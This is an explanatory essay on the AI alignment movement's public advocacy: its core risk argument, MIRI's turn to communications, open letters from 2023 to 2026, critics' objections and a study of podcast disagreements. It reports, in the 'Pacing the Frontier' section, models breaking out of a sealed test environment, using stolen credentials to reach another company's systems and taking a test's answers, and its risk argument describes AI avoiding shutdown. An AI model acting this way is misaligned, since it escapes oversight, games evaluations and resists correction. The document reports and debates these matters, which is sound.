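# The AI alignment movement in public: its advocates, arguments and debates

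## How a research community began to address the public

The AI alignment movement is a loose network of researchers, writers, donors and campaigners who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and permanently harm humanity, or even kill everyone. It is named after the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity at large, intend. People in the movement think that nobody has solved this problem and that companies and governments should act before far more capable systems exist. For about two decades they made this case mainly to one another, AI researchers, donors and officials. Since 2023 many have also made it to the general public, through open letters, podcasts, a bestselling book, staged debates, street protests and paid videos.

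The problem arises from how engineers make modern AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a system such as ChatGPT comes from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside a network until its outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes the system's aims into those numbers, and nobody can yet reliably work out the aims from them. Systems with different aims can also earn the same good score. If a company rewards a system for answers that human raters like, the system may end up aiming at true answers or at pleasing ones. Systems with either aim behave alike until a falsehood would please the raters more than the truth.

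### The argument for danger

Advocates, the people who argue in public that advanced AI poses a catastrophic risk, each tell the story differently, but most versions have five steps.

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, and no known law of nature stands in their way.
2. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. A system can be superb at getting results while the results it aims at are worthless to people.
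3. Developers cannot choose a system's aims precisely with present training methods, so a superintelligence would probably aim at something other than what people want.
4. Agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Almost any goal goes better with more money, energy and computing power, and almost any goal goes worse if somebody shuts the agent down first. This claim has the name instrumental convergence.
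5. Humans would lose a conflict with something that plans better than all their institutions. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would be in a position to learn from this one.

None of these steps requires a machine to be conscious or malicious. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described the pattern in the fourth step, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, later named it.

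Sceptics, who think the risk is very small, badly specified or given too much weight, dispute different steps of the argument. Some doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence. Others accept that it may come but think that training gives developers far more control over an AI than anyone has over a human being. Sceptics also object that the fourth step describes an agent that pursues a goal single-mindedly, when a capable AI system need not be built that way.

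People in the community often summarize their view as p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Small differences in the probability of each step can produce large differences in the result. Somebody who thinks each of the five steps is 95% likely, given the ones before it, arrives at about 77% for the whole chain. At 80% a step the result is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%. Many advocates reject this way of counting because they regard catastrophe as the default, with many routes leading to it, and think a long list of things must go right for safety. People's figures are also hard to compare directly, because some give the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, others give the overall chance, and few mention a deadline.

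### The community before ChatGPT

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, founded the movement's oldest organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI's (2024) *Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, nearly the reverse of the institute's present purpose, because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into what was then called "the Friendly AI problem" and decided that the assumption was completely wrong. The institute turned to alignment around 2003. The best-known advocate of the argument above therefore once believed the opposite of its second step.

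From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into building communities that would think about such risks. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well, and in 2009 he launched LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers formed what they call the rationality community. This community overlapped with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Effective altruist donors later paid for much of the field's growth, above all Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

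Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to people who didn't read forums. It made the case at length in an academic style, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended it. In January 2015, researchers from AI laboratories and people worried about extinction met in Puerto Rico. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) called the conference a landmark. It produced a research agenda and an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. The letter called for research without demanding that anyone stop anything, which helps explain why so many people could sign it.

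In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research programme the institute had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim" and did not think hard work alone offered a way out. Neither man concluded at that point that the institute should appeal to the public.

### The case for insider work

Advocates of this period mostly took jobs in laboratories, founded research groups, joined think tanks or advised governments in private, an approach people in the movement call the inside game. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gave a reason why it might work, though he was writing about AI researchers and campaigners in general, not just the alignment movement. Drawing on political scientists' studies, he argued that expert networks persuade best when an issue is new and uncertain, when they have access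 to decision-makers, and when policy is still in an early, technical phase. AI in 2020 met all those conditions. Skilled staff were also scarce, which gave them leverage over employers. After 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Department of Defense, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield expected the issue to become more political and the experts' window of influence to shrink.

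Later results partly bear him out. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading laboratories, and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But the insiders had worked quietly, so the executive order had no constituency to defend it when the Trump administration rescinded it.

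The preference for insider work also rested on objections to the alternative, which Katja Grace (2022) listed in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published the essay three weeks after ChatGPT came out. People around her feared that a slowdown would hold back the United States while other countries went ahead, or hold back careful companies while reckless ones did. They saw AI developers as valuable friends whom a campaign would antagonise. They thought it nearly impossible to convince AI professors, let alone a large share of humanity. Some of them associated the phrase "slowing down AI" with sabotage or terrorism, and Grace agreed with another writer that the subject had become something like a taboo.

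She was struck by the double standard of people who would happily spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed as unrealistic the idea of persuading others not to build a dangerous one. She pointed to technologies that societies have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetic engineering, and to the US drug regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her examples show that a valuable technology can be slowed, but they are less useful as a guide to how to do it. Visible accidents had turned people against nuclear power, and widely shared disgust had turned them against cloning, but AI had provoked neither reaction in 2022.

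Publicity also carried risks. Talk of how powerful AI will become can attract people who want to build it as readily as people who worry about it. Strange-sounding claims invite ridicule when they are badly put, and ridicule can harm experts who depend on their credibility with officials. Once a cause is associated with one political party, the other has a reason to oppose it. LessWrong's users also worried about how advocacy would affect their own thinking. A commenter on the site's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* thought that people there found advocacy distasteful and that much of this distaste was bias, but still asked how the movement could campaign without warping the habits of reasoning it had built.

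### Laughter in the briefing room

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and tens of millions of people tried a capable AI system for themselves. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that this was far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs.

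On 30 March Peter Doocy, a Fox News correspondent, asked White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre about the article. He quoted an expert's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), records laughter after the question. Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on his delivery. Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She said that the administration had a comprehensive process in place.

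The deadpan question accounts for some of the laughter, so the exchange is weak evidence of what the administration believed. It does show how poorly the argument was conveyed. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named Yudkowsky as the expert and printed his sentence in full, including its conditions. He was predicting the most likely result of building superhuman AI in anything like present circumstances. The question in the briefing room left out those conditions, and Doocy went on to ask whether the president worried that AI could become self-aware, a different fear from the one in the article.

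Some people took the laughter as a call to act. *Campaign for AI Safety*, a LessWrong post by the owner of a market research company, proposed a public awareness campaign whose only members so far were the owner and his wife. Until a couple of weeks before, he had thought human-level AI was nonsense. Commenters were kind and mostly told him to slow down. One warned him of the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each take a risky step alone and the most optimistic of them takes it, even if the others have good reasons to hold back. Another gave OpenAI as an example, arguing that Musk's haste to do something about AI had created the company that now led the race. A third replied that Musk had in fact discussed the plan at a dinner with several researchers who cared about safety. That correction does little to support the case for consultation, since OpenAI was founded even after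 that discussion.

### Elmore's case for going public

The community argued about the matter that September in the *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a series of posts on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site. Holly Elmore, who had come from animal advocacy and was organising protests for a pause, made the case for addressing the public. She thought the movement was using half of the available methods. In animal welfare, some groups negotiate with meat companies while others picket them, and the companies concede more to the negotiators because of the pickets.

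Elmore expected AI to work the same way. Outside testers need a company's permission to examine its models, but she thought a company under enough public pressure would invite them in. Support from voters would help politicians resist the industry's lobbyists. Because her aim was delay, she thought even clumsy rules would help, and she cited an estimate that a US federal body takes 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment. She also believed that working inside AI companies misleads the public, because few people expect someone who fears a technology to take a job building it.

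She demanded a global, indefinite pause on the most advanced models until it is safe to proceed. She liked that the demand was short and put the burden of proof on companies. She admitted that if Donald Trump took up the slogan, his opponents would drop it immediately. She also acknowledged that if a pause limited computing power while algorithms went on improving, the first big training run afterwards might bring a larger advance than anyone expected.

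An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory argued the other side five days later. The researcher agreed that public pressure would certainly get more done, but thought much of that work would be misdirected. Good alignment research is technical and hard to explain. A company worried about its image might let its safety team become little more than a compliance and publicity office, and legislators might ban the technique with the worst reputation, pushing companies towards a more dangerous one. The researcher favoured a pause that would begin only when tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, but doubted that this condition would survive a mass campaign.

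Elmore and the researcher both believed that advocacy could move governments and that a message for the public has to be crude. They disagreed about how a crude demand affects the more nuanced work inside AI companies. Elmore thought it gives insiders something to bargain with, while the researcher thought it changes what their employers reward. They also had a more basic disagreement about the companies themselves. The researcher believed that the best alignment work happened there, while Elmore saw the people there as dependent on the industry for pay and access.

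### MIRI puts communications first

MIRI had been changing course during the same months. In a January 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. The institute thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this plan was also very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other it knew of.

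The public's response had raised MIRI's hopes. Yudkowsky's article had been TIME's most visited page for a week, and non-specialists had reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected. The eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken out. In the same year as the laughter at the White House, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom), while senators and their staff took notes. This is evidence of attention, but asking for an estimate does not amount to endorsing a moratorium.

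Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She wrote that research remained the institute's greater strength over the longer term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers in laboratories was scarcer than philosophical argument aimed at the public. A reader on LessWrong warned that if alignment research seemed to make progress in the next few years, MIRI would lose its credibility on every other point because it had staked everything on the difficulty of that research. A reply in the thread said that MIRI should say what it believes, and would deserve to lose credibility if events proved it wrong. On the EA Forum, a supportive commenter noted that outreach may require quite different skills from alignment research. MIRI also had few staff for outreach, with only two people on its communications team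 at the start of 2024.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called broad public communication and policy change the organisation's "new top priority". In May, *Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, set out the objective of convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, worldwide. Several people had advised Duleba to be diplomatic, save up credibility and stay within the range of opinions that politicians treat as respectable. She declined, arguing that many organisations already did this, that audiences can tell when they are being handled, and that a softened message would not persuade anyone to adopt so drastic a measure. The main audience was policymakers and their advisers, with voters as a source of pressure on them. MIRI would not invest in protests. It planned a short book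 for general readers and hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy had become a bottleneck.

### Who speaks and who objects

The number of other advocates had grown. Founding writers such as Yudkowsky and Soares state the argument most starkly, though neither has built a leading AI system. Eminent scientists have the authority that these writers lack. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's systems. Former laboratory staff, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, can describe how the companies behave from the inside. Organisers such as Elmore, now of PauseAI US, try to get concerned people to join street protests. Rob Miles has explained alignment on YouTube since well before ChatGPT. He and Elmore both attended a protest at Meta's San Francisco building in September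 2023. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* records a conversation between them that jacobjacob arranged because he could not decide what to think of such protests.

The critics have less in common than the advocates do. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, disputes the technical premises. He thinks that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that engineers can build safe objectives into the systems that do. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender object that talk of extinction makes the companies' products sound more impressive and draws attention away from the harm they do now. The investor Marc Andreessen sees delay as the danger, because cures and wealth would arrive too late for people now living if the AI industry slowed down.

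Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are closer to the movement, since both research alignment and expect it to be manageable. In the EA Forum debate, Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire, and Pope argued that AIs are in important ways easier to control than people. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, objects to the campaign rather than the concern behind it. Transformer reports that he expects a popular movement to confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals and to harm the reputation of careful organisations by associating them with their most extreme supporters.

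## Open letters and statements, 2023 to 2026

People worried about advanced AI have signed five texts in large numbers since March 2023. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked for a six-month pause. It was published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence, followed two months later. FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. In March 2026 it announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on behalf of a wide coalition, and in July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier".

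The totals below are from the summer of 2026, except the Center for AI Safety's, which is from the launch of its one-sentence statement. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, recorded the figure for "Pacing the Frontier" on 2 August.

| Text | Main request | Signatures | Prominent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio |
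| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | The world treats extinction from AI as a priority | Hundreds | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | 71,390 | Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | 33 principles, including the same ban | More than 200 organisations, plus individuals | American Federation of Teachers, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader |
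| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government helps build the means to slow AI development | 1,324 | Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao |

### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

FLI's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The letter called for every laboratory to stop immediately, in a way that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for AI output and liability for harm. The dangers it listed included propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete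 and replace us".

The details of the demand were open to criticism, and within nine days the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had to publish a long set of answers, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). To define "more powerful than GPT-4", FLI suggested a threshold on the computing power used in training, which most researchers accepted as a rough measure of a system's power. FLI said six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It conceded that six months was also too short to create the new institutions it wanted, but hoped the pause would help build the political will for them. Some signatories had hedged their support, and some people listed as signatories had never signed, because the letter leaked before its release and people maliciously added names to it.

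No laboratory paused. The Decoder later concluded, in *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, that the letter had made headlines but had not affected the industry's pace. FLI pointed to other results. In the week of the letter, a policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI. FLI credits the letter with helping UNESCO press its member states, but the timing is weak evidence that the letter caused these events. In *The Pause Letter*, an anniversary post for FLI, which he co-founded, Aguirre (2024) still described an "out-of-control and unregulated race".

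By contrast, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that didn't specify who should do what, or by when. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized the pause letter for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed the CAIS statement, a single sentence that had no technical content, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted. Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's executives did not, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on LessWrong.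 The statement did not require OpenAI to do anything, whereas the pause letter would have stopped it from training its next model.

The pause letter has more signatures than the CAIS statement, with tens of thousands of names, but the totals are hard to compare. Anyone could sign FLI's letter online, whereas CAIS sought out experts and public figures and, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The pause letter's precise demand lost it the support of the people who would have had to carry it out. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Statement on AI Extinction*, who had signed and praised FLI's letter, thought CAIS's simple sentence would attract a broader coalition and keep the discussion on topic.

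CAIS had a modest aim, and the wording of its one-sentence statement suited it. The preamble, which was more than twice as long as the statement itself according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that the signatures should create "common knowledge". Many experts were privately worried, but each needed to know that others were too before speaking up felt safe. The statement served that aim well. Journalists could no longer treat fear of extinction as confined to a few writers on a forum, and pollsters used the wording in their surveys. However, the statement gave governments no help in deciding what to do.

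### Yudkowsky's objection that six months is too little

Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger. In his TIME article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", he wrote that he respected the signatories and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half that long, so laboratories would know little more after a six-month pause than before it.

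His indefinite, worldwide moratorium would allow no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. Lowering the cap partly addresses the worry, which Elmore acknowledged later that year, that algorithms would keep improving during a pause and make the next big training run a dangerous leap. International agreements would keep the banned work from moving abroad. His sentence about enforcing the ban with airstrikes started a separate dispute.

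If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a demand that laboratories would accept is useless, because it lets them continue the work that would kill everyone. The best defence of the pause letter is that a short halt would have shown that halting was possible and built some of the inspection systems a longer halt would need. Yudkowsky's proposal needed the same systems on a far larger scale, and neither idea was tested.

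### How later drafters handled the trade-off

FLI asked for much more in the Statement on Superintelligence than it had in 2023, yet it attracted a wider range of signatories. The proposed ban on developing superintelligence had no fixed end date and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) highlighted the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

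This is partly because the statement would ban something nobody has built. Its preamble praises "innovative AI tools" and distinguishes them from superintelligence, so signatories can keep using and even selling today's products. The statement also doesn't define how much scientific agreement or public support its two conditions require, so people with very different thresholds could accept both. But the ban would still cover what several companies say they are building, and none of the three laboratory chiefs who had signed the CAIS sentence was among the signatories at the launch.

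The number of signatures is uncertain. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, while FLI's general list of open letters showed 134,015 in August. Names from partner campaigns may explain some of the gap, since the smaller total includes 5,000 from a petition by Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses.

The Pro-Human Declaration attracted many endorsers despite its length. FLI's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), described a coalition of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. The declaration repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence almost word for word, then calls for off-switches, labels on AI-generated content, tests of chatbots for their effect on suicidal users, and a ban on legal personhood for AI. Actors, teachers, evangelical leaders and bereaved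 parents can each find principles written with them in mind. Nearly all of the 33 principles put the burden on AI companies, so most endorsers give up nothing by agreeing. The Project Liberty Institute still attached a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they could become policy. The organisations listed also include a travel website and a sports-photography firm, so the length of the list is a poor guide to the declaration's political weight.

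"Pacing the Frontier" has fewer names, but its signatories work at the AI companies themselves. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the models used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test they were being given. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development, but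 did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

A launch-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By one estimate, based on a signature count and staff numbers from LinkedIn, nearly 10% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The signatories were a small minority of staff, but they included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, so it was not a revolt against management.

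The drafters chose the verb "pace" over "pause", and people with incompatible plans signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed that the signatories disagree, as their own comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy is "not in favor of stopping" and looks forward to a world of many superintelligences. Another colleague, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan.

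Soares, MIRI's president, criticized the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted and answered his criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Soares rejected the words "To realize AI's potential" because they presented AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. He thought "emerging risks" was the strongest of the letter's three reasons for buying time, but also ambiguous. He suspected that ordinary readers would take it to mean models that sometimes break out and hack a company, while many signatories had in mind machines that displace humanity. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising better commutes. He would have preferred the signatories to say that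 society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but still supported the published wording. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it, because many fewer people would have signed if the statement had used the word "stop". Soares's complaint is close to the one Yudkowsky made in 2023, but it concerns a different concession. "Pacing the Frontier" proposes a preparatory policy and leaves out extinction, while the CAIS sentence named extinction and proposed no policy.

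The phrase caught on quickly. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma is that each laboratory gains by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. The employees had asked government to act, but in a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to coordinate on pacing, saying that little else was likely to prevent a catastrophe. One OpenAI signatory had already mentioned that competitors who agree to slow down may face antitrust problems.

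Two readers of Zvi's post disagreed about whether such letters influence US policy. One thought letters work when employees use them to press their own managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring Altman back, but doubted that this one would change policy. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that policymakers often don't know what matters and that a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting.

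### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The first footnote of the pause letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title refers to the paper's view that such models string words together by statistical pattern, without reference to meaning. The four objected to the letter in a reply of 31 March 2023, arguing that the harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems now. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They said that talk of powerful "digital minds" slipping out of control adds to the hype and takes attention away from the firms responsible. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability, and they agreed with some of the letter's proposals,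 such as watermarking.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that alignment researchers and researchers of AI's present harms make about each other. Those who study present harms say that the extinction story distracts regulators, academics and funders from problems such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests. They also suspect that the story appeals to wealthy people because AI is unlikely to harm them in any other way. Alignment researchers answer that their critics offer labels such as "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that fixing today's harms while ignoring uncontrollable AI could amount to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

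Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. If it is close to impossible in the foreseeable future, work on it diverts money from people whom AI is hurting today, but if it is likely, the charge of distraction applies to those who focus on present harms. They also found that both groups distrust technology companies and support many of the same regulations. In its answers on the pause letter, FLI similarly wrote that the two kinds of concern were not mutually exclusive and that it had backed the EU's AI Act. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of both misinformation and extinction when he launched the one-sentence statement.

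Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one part of the objection, that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as a benefit to society, then rated how much various risks worried them. If the objection were right, those who read the catastrophic headlines should have worried less about present harms.

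In three large preregistered experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not change concern about immediate harms. Respondents were much more worried about immediate harms to begin with. These results are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines distract readers from those harms.

But the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study read a few headlines and answered immediately, so their answers may not reflect the effect of three years of news coverage. A person can fear both extinction and a biased hiring algorithm, but a small regulator has to choose what its staff will investigate, and a foundation can spend each grant only once. The critics were complaining about regulators and funders at least as much as about readers. The study does not settle whether money and official attention shifted, and a survey of the public could hardly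 do so.

In 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued that the corporations controlling AI were a greater danger than any machine that might escape their control. In 2026 she endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, which addresses both dangers. This is some evidence that people who disagree about which danger is greater can form a coalition, but it is only one person's endorsement, and the declaration's list of 33 principles does not require signatories to rank the two.

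### The charge that companies sign to gain from regulation

On the day the CAIS sentence was published, the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect established firms from competitors. Two weeks before he signed, Altman had told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. OpenAI could afford lawyers and safety tests, but a start-up or a volunteer project that gives its models away might not be able to.

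Andreessen made the argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" through a comparison with Prohibition. Baptists had campaigned sincerely against alcohol, and bootleggers grew rich once it was illegal. He cast believers in AI risk as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted regulation as the bootleggers, who stood to gain a government-protected cartel. The comparison is hard to dismiss because the advocates can be entirely sincere and still give companies the rules they want.

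The usual reply is that many signatories had nothing to sell. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely. Omohundro and Bostrom had also argued that AI could be dangerous before OpenAI existed, and a company's motive for repeating a claim does not make the claim false. These points defend the argument better than they defend the companies. Altman gave up nothing by signing the CAIS statement, so his signature is weak evidence of what he would give up for safety.

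The pause proposed in the letter would have hurt OpenAI badly, and Altman did not sign. But a pause could have helped OpenAI's rivals. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had registered his own new AI company thirteen days before FLI published it.

The motives behind "Pacing the Frontier" are harder to judge. Experts told Nolan that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so the laboratories want rules that bind everyone at once. They might want this because they are sincerely afraid and trapped in a race, or because they lead the market and would like the race to stop while they are ahead. OpenAI has said that it hopes to help develop the tools for pacing, which means a company subject to those tools would help design them. The anonymous signatures fit the marketing theory poorly, since anonymous signatories gain no credit and add no prestige to the list.

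The Pro-Human Declaration addresses the suspicion that AI companies want regulation for their own protection. One principle, titled "No Regulatory Capture", would deny AI companies undue influence over the rules that govern them. Others would make developers liable for defective systems and impose criminal penalties on executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. A company seeking to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for these measures.

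## Podcast interviews: where advocates and sceptics disagree

Long podcast interviews let advocates explain their fears more fully than open letters did, and in early 2023 they became one of the movement's main outlets. In February Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, whose hosts titled the episode "We're All Gonna Die". At the end of March he spoke to Lex Fridman, a computer scientist whose interviews typically last two or three hours. The sceptics LeCun and Andreessen also appeared on Fridman's podcast, and both said that fears of extinction were misplaced.

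Fridman usually interviews one guest at a time, so listeners can hear both LeCun and Yudkowsky without hearing either answer the other. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), the business-school researchers Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to compare guests' views by using language models to analyse what they said about AI in episodes 1 to 493, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers wanted to know whether opponents disagree about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values, because these call for different remedies. Better data, for example, can settle a dispute about facts but not one about values.

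### From transcripts to disagreements

At every stage, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude did the task separately, then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and wrote the final version. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. From each summary they extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unspoken premises that the argument needed. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unspoken premise.

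The models then sorted conclusions by topic and labelled each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Of the 209 conclusions on existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gave 9,182 pairs, after excluding 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person.

The models classified each pair of conclusions by whether one person could hold both. They labelled 7,526 of the pairs about extinction (82%) as incompatible, compared with only 37% of the pairs about jobs and 26% of those about AI and human relationships. This suggests that guests who disagree about extinction are mostly answering the same question.

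Finally, the models identified the particular claims that clashed in each conflicting pair. They classed a clash as a root disagreement if it did not depend on any other, and as derivative if settling a root disagreement would resolve it. The table shows the average share of each type among the root disagreements about existential risk, next to its share among all the premises in the same arguments.

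| Type of premise | What it claims | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One thing leads to or prevents another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
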